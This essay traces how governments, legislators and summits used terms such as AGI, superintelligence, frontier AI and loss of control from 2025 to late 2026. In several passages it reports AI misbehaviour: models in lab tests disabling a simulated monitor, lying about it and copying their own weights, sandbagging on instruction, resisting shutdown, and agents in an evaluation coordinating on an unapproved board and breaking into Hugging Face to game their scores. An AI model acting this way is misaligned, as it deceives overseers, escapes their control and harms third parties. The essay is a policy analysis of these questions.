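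There is moderate evidence that the omission of AGI and superintelligence from America's AI Action Plan was deliberate. In August David Sacks, the president's AI adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, wrote on X that the "doomer" account of the future had been wrong. He said it predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, because the leading companies' models had similar abilities. Someone with this view would have little reason to put AGI in a national strategy.

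At the plan's launch, Trump complained about the word "artificial" and said the name should be changed because the technology was "genius". Fourteen months later, he ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence". His dislike of the old name therefore predates any model or incident in 2026, although one of those could still explain the timing of the order.

On 24 November Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. It directed the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers and datasets, train scientific models on them, and build AI agents that could test hypotheses and "automate research workflows". The order also called for a review of robotic laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction. It compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the 2024 commission had done with its AGI programme.

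This is automated research, but not specifically automated AI research. The priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Better semiconductors would make it cheaper to train AI, so the programme could contribute to a feedback loop of AI improvement. The order doesn't contain that argument or any mention of AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. An official could support the order while expecting AI to remain a laboratory tool.

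### "Artificial superintelligence" in a Senate bill

Members of Congress were less cautious. At a House hearing on competition with China in June, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats of the day. On 29 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which used the term.

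The senators defined "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

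The second characteristic is the usual standard for AGI, since the system only has to match people in most fields. The 2024 commission had made the reverse mistake, so in less than a year Congress had received two proposals that more or less swapped the names of the two levels.

The third characteristic also narrows the bill's definition, because a system that outperformed every living scientist but could not modify itself would not count as an artificial superintelligence. The sponsors made danger part of the definition, much as Anderljung and colleagues had done with "frontier AI" in 2023.

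The bill would require developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released such a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would examine "automated AI development capabilities" and scheming, and assess whether systems could reach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence. It would also suggest what the government should do if superintelligence looked likely, with nationalisation among the options. The bill describes AI as advancing towards "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" but never uses the term AGI.

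AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), based on a copy collected in February 2026, also lists the bill as not enacted. The wording is therefore good evidence that two senators from different parties took superintelligence seriously, but it gives little evidence of what the Senate as a whole thought.

### What became law

On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a state law on frontier AI. The law uses more modest terms than their bill, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. SB 53 has the same threshold as the Senate bill and Biden's revoked order, but most of its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

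SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, which the ministers in Seoul had left out of their framework. The law doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research.

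The EU code, the California law and the Senate bill all cover loss of control, but they would apply to quite different events.

| Text | Legal status at the end of 2025 | What counts as loss of control | Would a chatbot that merely ignored an instruction count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in support of a binding law | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No, if its developer could still correct it |
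| California's SB 53 | State law | Not defined; a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury | No, unless someone was hurt |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposal | Any of seven behaviours, including acting "contrary to its instruction" or departing from operators' rules | Yes |

The senators' definition is so wide that loss of control would be an everyday event, and an agency applying it might receive thousands of reports about misbehaving chatbots and struggle to find the serious ones. California's definition is too narrow. A model could escape its developer's control for a week and, if it injured nobody, might not meet that part of the reporting rule. The law partly makes up for this by also requiring reports when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

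The origin of SB 53's definitions is well documented. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group reported in June 2025, and legislators mentioned it in the opening findings of SB 53, which is strong evidence that the veto and the report shaped the law.

AGI entered federal law in the annual defence act that Trump signed on 18 December. Section 1535 told the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee was to study the likely course of advanced AI, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It was also to track the progress of America's adversaries and propose a policy for the Pentagon. Congress thus accepted AGI as something officials should prepare for. It didn't adopt the 2024 commission's plan for a race, and the section places no duties on private developers.

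Setting up a committee takes little commitment, so legislators can agree to it even when they dispute the forecast. A legislator who gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years could vote for this committee on the same grounds as a colleague who expected AGI in two years.

### Measuring the pace of agents

Scientists had meanwhile found ways to measure some of what politicians were naming. In March 2025 the American testing group METR published a study that measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. The length of the tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

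Britain's AI Security Institute used METR's method on its own cybersecurity tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), published in December, found that the length of tasks models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute considered this doubling time an upper estimate. Such tasks took an expert less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by the middle of 2025. At that rate, task length grows about 13-fold in two and a half years, enough to go from five minutes to a little over an hour.

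The institute had also tested models on software tasks outside cybersecurity. On tasks longer than an hour, their success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025. Some of the progress came from "scaffolds", programs around a model that let it use tools or divide a job into steps. On one set of software problems, the best scaffold in late 2024 raised the success rate by almost 40% compared with minimal support. A model's abilities can therefore improve after training, so a regulator who counts only training operations will miss part of the change.

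British officials had dropped "loss of control" from their announcement when they renamed the institute in February, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the subject its own section. The institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. On simplified tests of self-replication, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also underperform on purpose when testers told them to. But the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves or underperform.

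The institute's tests of autonomy also included simplified AI research and development tasks, where it described the risk as "AI dramatically increasing the rate of AI development". But a model that can do a few hours of well-defined engineering may still be bad at choosing which experiment to run. The institute warned people not to read its results as a forecast. Even so, the Guardian reported that the institute thought AGI was plausible in the coming years, because AI was matching or beating experts in a growing number of fields.

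Bengio's team published two updates to the International AI Safety Report that autumn and kept its preferred term, "general-purpose AI". In the October update, they attributed recent gains mainly to training models to reason step by step and giving them more computation for each problem, rather than to making them larger. They also noted evidence that models could sometimes tell when they were being tested, which makes measurements of propensity less reliable. The November update covered safeguards and companies' risk management.

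### How much the year's events explain

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, was probably the most discussed forecast of the year. It describes AI companies automating their own research in stages and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. It came out on 3 April, six days before the Commission's AI Continent plan. That was too late for it to be the source of the plan's forecast, because many departments had to approve the plan. The first draft of the EU code had covered automated research months earlier.

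Vance told the New York Times in May that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, *AI 2027*, so the scenario had reached the White House. But the Action Plan contains none of its main ideas, and Sacks publicly rejected that kind of story. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which combines scheming, automated AI development and possible nationalisation, is closer to the scenario. The evidence that *AI 2027* influenced the bill is weak, however, because the bill doesn't cite it and the two senators had been hearing such warnings since at least July 2023, when Amodei and Bengio testified before them.

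Company heads were also using the word "superintelligence" more often. In June Altman described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company, and at the end of the month Meta put its AI work into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The senators introduced their bill three months later. The timing and the shared word are also weak evidence that the senators took the term from the companies, since the bill names neither. One part of the senators' definition has a clearer source. Its test of whether a system exhibits certain characteristics, or could easily be modified to do so, closely follows the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order.

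Measured gains in AI agents' abilities are the best-supported explanation for the change in official language. The evidence is strong for the British report, which is about those measurements, and for the AI Continent plan. Just before they forecast AGI, the Commission's officials wrote that models had developed from processing text to "reasoning, multimodal capabilities and agentic behaviour", and that this trend would continue. They cited no test results, so they may have been relying on a general impression of progress, which company announcements would also have shaped.

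The Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence on 22 October. The signatories wanted to prohibit its development until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, an unusually wide range for a petition about AI. The statement begins with the fact that leading companies have made superintelligence their goal, which is strong evidence that the companies' own language helped provoke the statement.

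The call for a prohibition came too late to influence the EU code, the Action Plan, SB 53 or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Genesis Mission order and the defence act followed it, but the order contains no restriction on superintelligence, and the act directs officials to prepare for AGI rather than prevent it. No government adopted the call in 2025, though members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence in 2026.

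## January to mid-September 2026: New Delhi, the G7 and a summer of incidents

In February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, signed a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He described model tests and "dangerous capability thresholds" as practical ways to prevent serious failures. Later that month India hosted the fourth AI summit, whose declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". A French minister had also signed the foreword to the previous report before the Paris summit, where the governments used little of that report's vocabulary.

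### The scientists' range of futures

Yoshua Bengio's team covered less than in 2025, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They justified this by quoting the Bletchley declaration's sentence about particular safety risks arising at the "frontier". Governments had dropped the subject in Paris, but the scientists could still cite the 2023 wording as their mandate.

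The team wrote that progress up to 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems began to speed up AI research. The OECD turned this range into four scenarios and considered all of them plausible.

| OECD scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | How this comes about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger models stop paying off, investment falls or no major new algorithms appear | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
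| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant that remembers things but can't reliably learn new skills | Existing methods still bring gains, but smaller ones | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, under high-level direction | Training runs grow, reasoning improves and researchers find new algorithms | Moore's law for computer chips |
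| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work as good as a person's or better, like a "human-level remote worker" | The same, plus algorithmic breakthroughs and more and more help from AI in developing AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The fourth scenario fits the definition of AGI in the scientists' glossary, which is close to the usual one, but their section on 2030 uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Officials can probably use "human-level remote workers" more easily, because the phrase describes what an employer could use the system for and doesn't require anyone to accept a disputed concept.

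A range this wide gives ministers little help with a decision, since they can cite it to support either preparing for an emergency or waiting. The scientists found little agreement among experts about which scenario was most likely.

The scientists did have one measured trend, METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every seven months. Agents now succeeded about 80% of the time on well-defined tasks that take an expert 30 minutes. If the doubling continued, they would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. But the scientists' evidence ended in December 2025, and the trend was already getting steeper. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days for tasks that models complete half the time. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated that the length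 of tasks completed 80% of the time, another METR measure, was doubling about every four months. Getting from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, so it would take 28 months at the scientists' rate and about 16 at the institute's.

Their figures for computation also need careful reading. They wrote in one place that the computation used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow about 3,000-fold if the trend continued. At the fivefold yearly growth they reported, 125-fold is three years of growth and 3,000-fold is about five.

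British officials had called AI research "mostly non-automated" in 2023. By the 2026 report, developers routinely used AI to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. It was much less clear whether this would speed up progress. In a pilot study, experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they had in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

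Tests of research engineering also gave mixed results. Agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones, and the tests left out much of what slows real laboratories, such as unclear goals and long waits for results. The scientists nevertheless described recursive self-improvement, writing that if each advance that sped up AI research also helped to produce the next one, "decades of progress could happen in years".

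Bengio's team defined loss of control much as they had in 2025, adding that regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Ministers in Seoul had named capability and propensity as two conditions for a model to evade oversight. Bengio's team added a third, that people must deploy the system where it has, or can get, enough access to do harm.

The evidence for the first two conditions came mostly from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own weights. But agents still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. As in earlier editions, the scientists concluded that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control and reported that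 experts disagreed about future ones, with some considering human extinction plausible.

### What governments accepted in New Delhi

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) uses almost none of this vocabulary. It doesn't mention frontier AI, loss of control, AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research. It calls the arrival of AI "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution" but doesn't describe how fast AI is changing. The governments organised their aims under seven *chakras*, or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI. The passage on science is about giving researchers in more countries access to AI.

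The closest thing to a safety passage is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Even in Paris, governments had used the phrase "Trust and Safety" and commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention any earlier summit or Bengio's report, although Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had written in his foreword that the summit would showcase the report. The word "frontier" still appeared in a separate set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes.

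Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the American government rejected global governance of AI. According to earlier reports, the United States was expected to stay out of the declaration, as it had in Paris. But both the United States and China had endorsed the text when it appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

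The American signature is consistent with Kratsios's speech. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "governance". The signatories also promised to respect national sovereignty, and they mostly "take note of" the summit's new networks and guidelines, which commits nobody to joining or following them.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. A year earlier its government had refused to sign the Paris statement, saying that it lacked clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. The New Delhi text has less on global governance and hardly more on national security. This is some evidence for the sceptics' view that Britain refused in Paris because it didn't want to sign without the United States, though it may simply have expected less of the New Delhi summit.

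The number of signatories differs between reports because governments kept joining. The first count was 88. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A list on an Indian embassy's website has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it was probably drawn up between those counts. The final 91 include the EU and a UN fund for agriculture, so 89 countries signed, more than three times as many as at Bletchley. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that the text contained little anyone could object to.

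### A secret threshold for "frontier"

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It begins by criticizing "overly burdensome regulation" and praising the president for removing it. The next paragraph is more cautious, saying that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations" that agencies must deal with together.

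Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". This gave "frontier" a new meaning, because the British definition covers models that match the best of their day, while the American one covers models that are good enough at hacking. A second-rate general model might therefore count even if the world's best model for biology did not. Anderljung and colleagues had also defined the frontier by danger in 2023, but they included biological weapons and escape from human control. The American threshold is secret, so the public can't find out which models the government means by the term.

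Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners". They could also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Taking part was voluntary under Trump's order, whereas Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report their largest training runs.

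The order focuses more on defence and less on winning than the AI Action Plan of July 2025 did. It still refers to America's "global AI dominance", but most of its instructions are about protecting government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

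The order is also narrower than the plan. It doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, which the plan did, or research on keeping badly behaved models in check. It doesn't use the terms "loss of control," "AGI," "superintelligence" or "automated AI research." One section, evidently written with human criminals in mind, directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to do it.

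### Evian and Geneva

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. For the first time, founders and chief executives of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined them for a working session, as the G7 Research Group (2026) noted. The leaders adopted nine statements. One, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), is mainly about energy prices and trade imbalances but has a paragraph on AI.

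At Evian, the G7 leaders referred to the "rapid advancement of capabilities of frontier artificial intelligence models". At Bletchley, governments had described the change in AI as "rapid and uncertain". The Evian wording drops "uncertain" and applies "rapid" to what the best models can do, which makes it a firmer claim about progress. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including for jobs and productivity, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information. But the statement doesn't mention loss of control, AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research. In 2023 the G7's code of conduct had at least warned developers about models copying themselves and "training other models".

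The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). So America's allies at Evian worried both that someone might use frontier AI against their banks and that they might not be allowed to use it themselves. The second worry is closer to the concerns of Paris and New Delhi than to those of Bletchley.

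The UN's scientific panel wrote more plainly about control. Governments had promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and it published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026. The panel's 40 members came from every region of the world and didn't represent their governments. According to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, they warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The UN resolution of 2024 had contained no similar statements.

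The texts differ partly because scientists wrote the report and diplomats wrote the resolution. Bengio, whose team produced the International AI Safety Report, also co-chaired the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His team had described its report as a narrower complement to the panel's work, which also covers the economy, human rights, culture and children. Because Bengio had a leading role in both, the panel's warning about control adds less independent confirmation than a second international report would seem to provide, but it did put the issue before far more governments.

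UN officials talked about speed by comparing AI with the governments trying to regulate it. UN News' *AI explained* said AI was "moving faster than governments can keep up" and that the chance to set up effective global governance might not last. The comparison would hold even if technical progress were only moderate. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told governments "Do not wait" when he launched the report, in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). He argued that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have.

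On 6 and 7 July the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN had invited all 193 member states, less than five months after Kratsios had rejected global governance in New Delhi. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers Evian and Geneva as part of a series of meetings held within about six weeks. Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with the technology on its own, then asked whether the UN's members would act.

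### Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and the question of cause

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The G7 leaders wrote at Evian that they were acting "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models", which is strong evidence that recent developments prompted their paragraph. The evidence that Mythos was one of them is moderate, because the leaders didn't name a model, but techpartner.news connected their discussions with experts' concern about Mythos.

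Trump's order doesn't name Mythos either, but it includes a clearinghouse for software flaws and early access for trusted defenders, which a government might want after seeing such a model. However, the Action Plan had already called in 2025 for testing frontier models for cyber risks. The evidence that Mythos prompted the order is therefore weak, though stronger than the timing alone.

In June Anthropic published an essay on automated AI research. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that if the trend continued, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. These were the company's own figures. Employees of AI companies also signed a letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development. There is only weak evidence that the essay or the letter changed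 any government's wording before mid-September. The leaders' growth statement at Evian did not mention AI research by AI, although the head of Anthropic had been present.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them.

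The incident was not a loss of control as Bengio's report defines it, because OpenAI was able to contain the agents, but it would easily count as one under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, which includes any departure from an operator's rules. Trump's June order fits the case badly. Its voluntary framework centres on the weeks before a release, but the agents did their damage during a test, and no criminal had told them to attack Hugging Face.

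By 11 September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. This is strong evidence that the breach led to the investigation, but not that it changed Hawley's views, because he had introduced his bill on superintelligence and loss of control more than nine months earlier. Company heads also became more direct. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He wanted outside evaluators in the laboratories and coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier.

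The British government was slower to act. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it said it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. Its recommendations don't bind ministers. The committee had begun its inquiry in 2025, so the summer's incidents can't have prompted it, though they may have made its call for a bill easier to defend.

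Safety language returned before the July breach, in Trump's order, the Evian statement and the UN panel's report, so alarm at the breach can't explain its return. Forecasts of fast progress don't explain the order and the Evian statement well either, since neither contains a prediction about AI. Their drafters were responding to what models could already do to software, which also explains why they wrote about "frontier" models and cybersecurity but not about control. Scientists did write about control, relying largely on laboratory tests, and Bengio's team had also done so in 2025.

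The breach led to a Senate investigation but had not yet changed how the White House talked about AI. By 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails and said that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

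## September to December 2026: the United States renames AI "Super Intelligence"

Donald Trump was calling AI "Super Intelligence" by 22 September 2026, when the military news site Defense One published Croxton's explanation of the phrase. He had wanted to drop the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, but the replacement was new. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described this as progressives drawing a line against one type of AI. Trump was therefore promoting AI under nearly the same name as the type that Sanders and Casar wanted to ban.

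The phrase entered diplomacy on 25 September, when the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios and Reuters reported the American account that both sides had agreed to the term. Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of it, but their statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American claim of agreement looks exaggerated, because a government that had adopted the term would presumably have used it in its own statement. Still, the two accounts could both be accurate if the Chinese had simply not objected to the Americans using the phrase.

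### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss the risks of AI, according to the Hindustan Times. The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Arnold & Porter lists four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the controls worked. An outside auditor would also check the controls, and an independent committee of the board would hear from everyone involved.

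The controls are also supposed to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during a test in July. Unlike Trump's June order, the accord also covers training. The accord's content is much stronger evidence of a connection to the breach than the dates alone would be. But Arnold & Porter's account of the accord doesn't mention the breach, and without confirmation from a drafter the evidence is still weak.

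The accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers. They needed the older word because, if "Super Intelligence" means all AI, a commitment about it would also apply to companies that make spam filters, which don't need a board committee on biological weapons. So on the day of the renaming, the White House still relied on "frontier" to identify the models it worried about. The four layers cover part of what others call loss of control, but they don't mention AGI, superintelligence in the research sense or automated AI research.

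The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Arnold & Porter warned that it could still have legal consequences. A listed company that broke its public promise might have misled investors, and courts or insurers might come to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed.

### What the renaming order does

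Trump signed the renaming order, Executive Order 14434, a few hours after the lunch. The order doesn't mention the accord. He argued in its first section that American technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use seventy years earlier.

This is historically doubtful. The researchers who coined the term, in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They listed self-improvement among the topics to study. They badly underestimated how long the work would take, but they aimed to build machines at least as capable as any AI product sold in 2026.

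Trump also wrote, more reasonably, that frontier systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly amplify what people can do. That is a fair objection to "artificial", which suggests imitation, but it doesn't justify choosing "super" as the replacement. The order's only claim about pace is that capabilities are "rapidly advancing", with no date, measurement or mechanism. It mentions frontier systems but not loss of control, AGI or automated AI research.

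As far as the law permits, agencies must use the new term in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute. They don't have to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents, so Trump's June order keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

Trump also wrote that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Nobody outside the government can be sure what this means, but read literally, it might allow an official to ignore a letter about "AI". Arnold & Porter advised companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, but to keep the old terms when citing statutes and contracts that use them. A company bidding for government work may therefore need both the old and new terms in one document.

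In the first section, Trump justifies the new name by what "today's frontier systems" can do. But section 3 for now defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which covers far more than those few models.

Section 3 also includes a plan to fix this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation with a new definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". He also had to advise on whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of AI, and on which other laws would need amending. No public report of a submission had appeared by 4 December, but Kratsios may have met the deadline, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

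Each of his options had a drawback. A definition as broad as the old one would change the label without reflecting the capabilities in section 1. If a definition covering only very capable systems replaced the old one, laws written for AI in general could stop applying to ordinary software, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Keeping both definitions would require a name for everything below the new line, and the obvious name, "AI", is the one officials have orders not to use. Only Congress can settle this, and Democrats won control of both houses on 3 November.

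On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work and keep the American lead, according to Vedomosti's *Трамп поручил сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His appointment suggests that the White House saw AI partly as a security matter, although the order had referred only to promise and "limitless opportunities".

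### A spam filter and a frontier model

The existing legal definition of AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Under this definition, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It must also take in information about its environment, turn that information into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out what to report or do.

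Take a spam filter that learns from examples. Its owner has set the objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. The filter takes in the text of each message. From thousands of emails that users have marked, it estimates how often each word turns up in junk and in ordinary mail. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 5% of junk and 0.1% of ordinary mail, and half of all mail is junk. A message containing "prize" is then about 98% likely to be junk, since 5 divided by 5.1 is roughly 0.98, and the filter diverts it. This meets every part of the definition, so the filter is Super Intelligence. (A filter that only blocks a list of addresses someone typed in is harder to classify, because it builds no model.)

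A frontier model meets the same definition just as easily. An agency that reports using "SI" might therefore have bought either one.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, uses a much narrower definition. A system is an artificial superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a "broad range" of fields or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

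The spam filter fails both tests, since it does one task and can't plan. The frontier model is harder to classify because that depends on which humans it is compared with. On written tests in law, medicine, mathematics and programming, the leading models of 2026 do at least as well as a typical adult, so by that standard they might already be illegal under the bill. They probably aren't illegal if the standard is a specialist carrying out a long project with unclear goals.

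Sanders and Casar evidently had something beyond existing models in mind. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and also pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new federal department had rules in place. The pause would be largely pointless if the ban already covered existing frontier models. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the department's head would adjust each year. The EU's AI Act uses the same number, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 set a threshold ten times higher.

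If the filter was trained on a million emails of 200 words each, using 100 operations per word, its training took 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 500 trillion times fewer than the threshold.

| System | "Super Intelligence" under the order? | "Artificial superintelligence" under the bill? | Covered by the bill's pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from examples | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that beats every person | Yes | No, because it does only one thing | No, unless its training reached 10²⁵ operations |
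| Frontier model of late 2026 | Yes | Arguable: it depends on which people are the standard | Yes, if its training reached 10²⁵ operations |
| System far better than people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

News reports made the bill's definition sound stricter than it is. The Standard described AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* described AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. Under the sponsors' own summary, a system only has to match people, and only across a "broad range". That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to superintelligence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same mislabelling.

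The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" appears in both bills, so Sanders and Casar's drafters very probably worked from the earlier text. But they loosened it by omitting its requirements about long autonomous work and self-modification.

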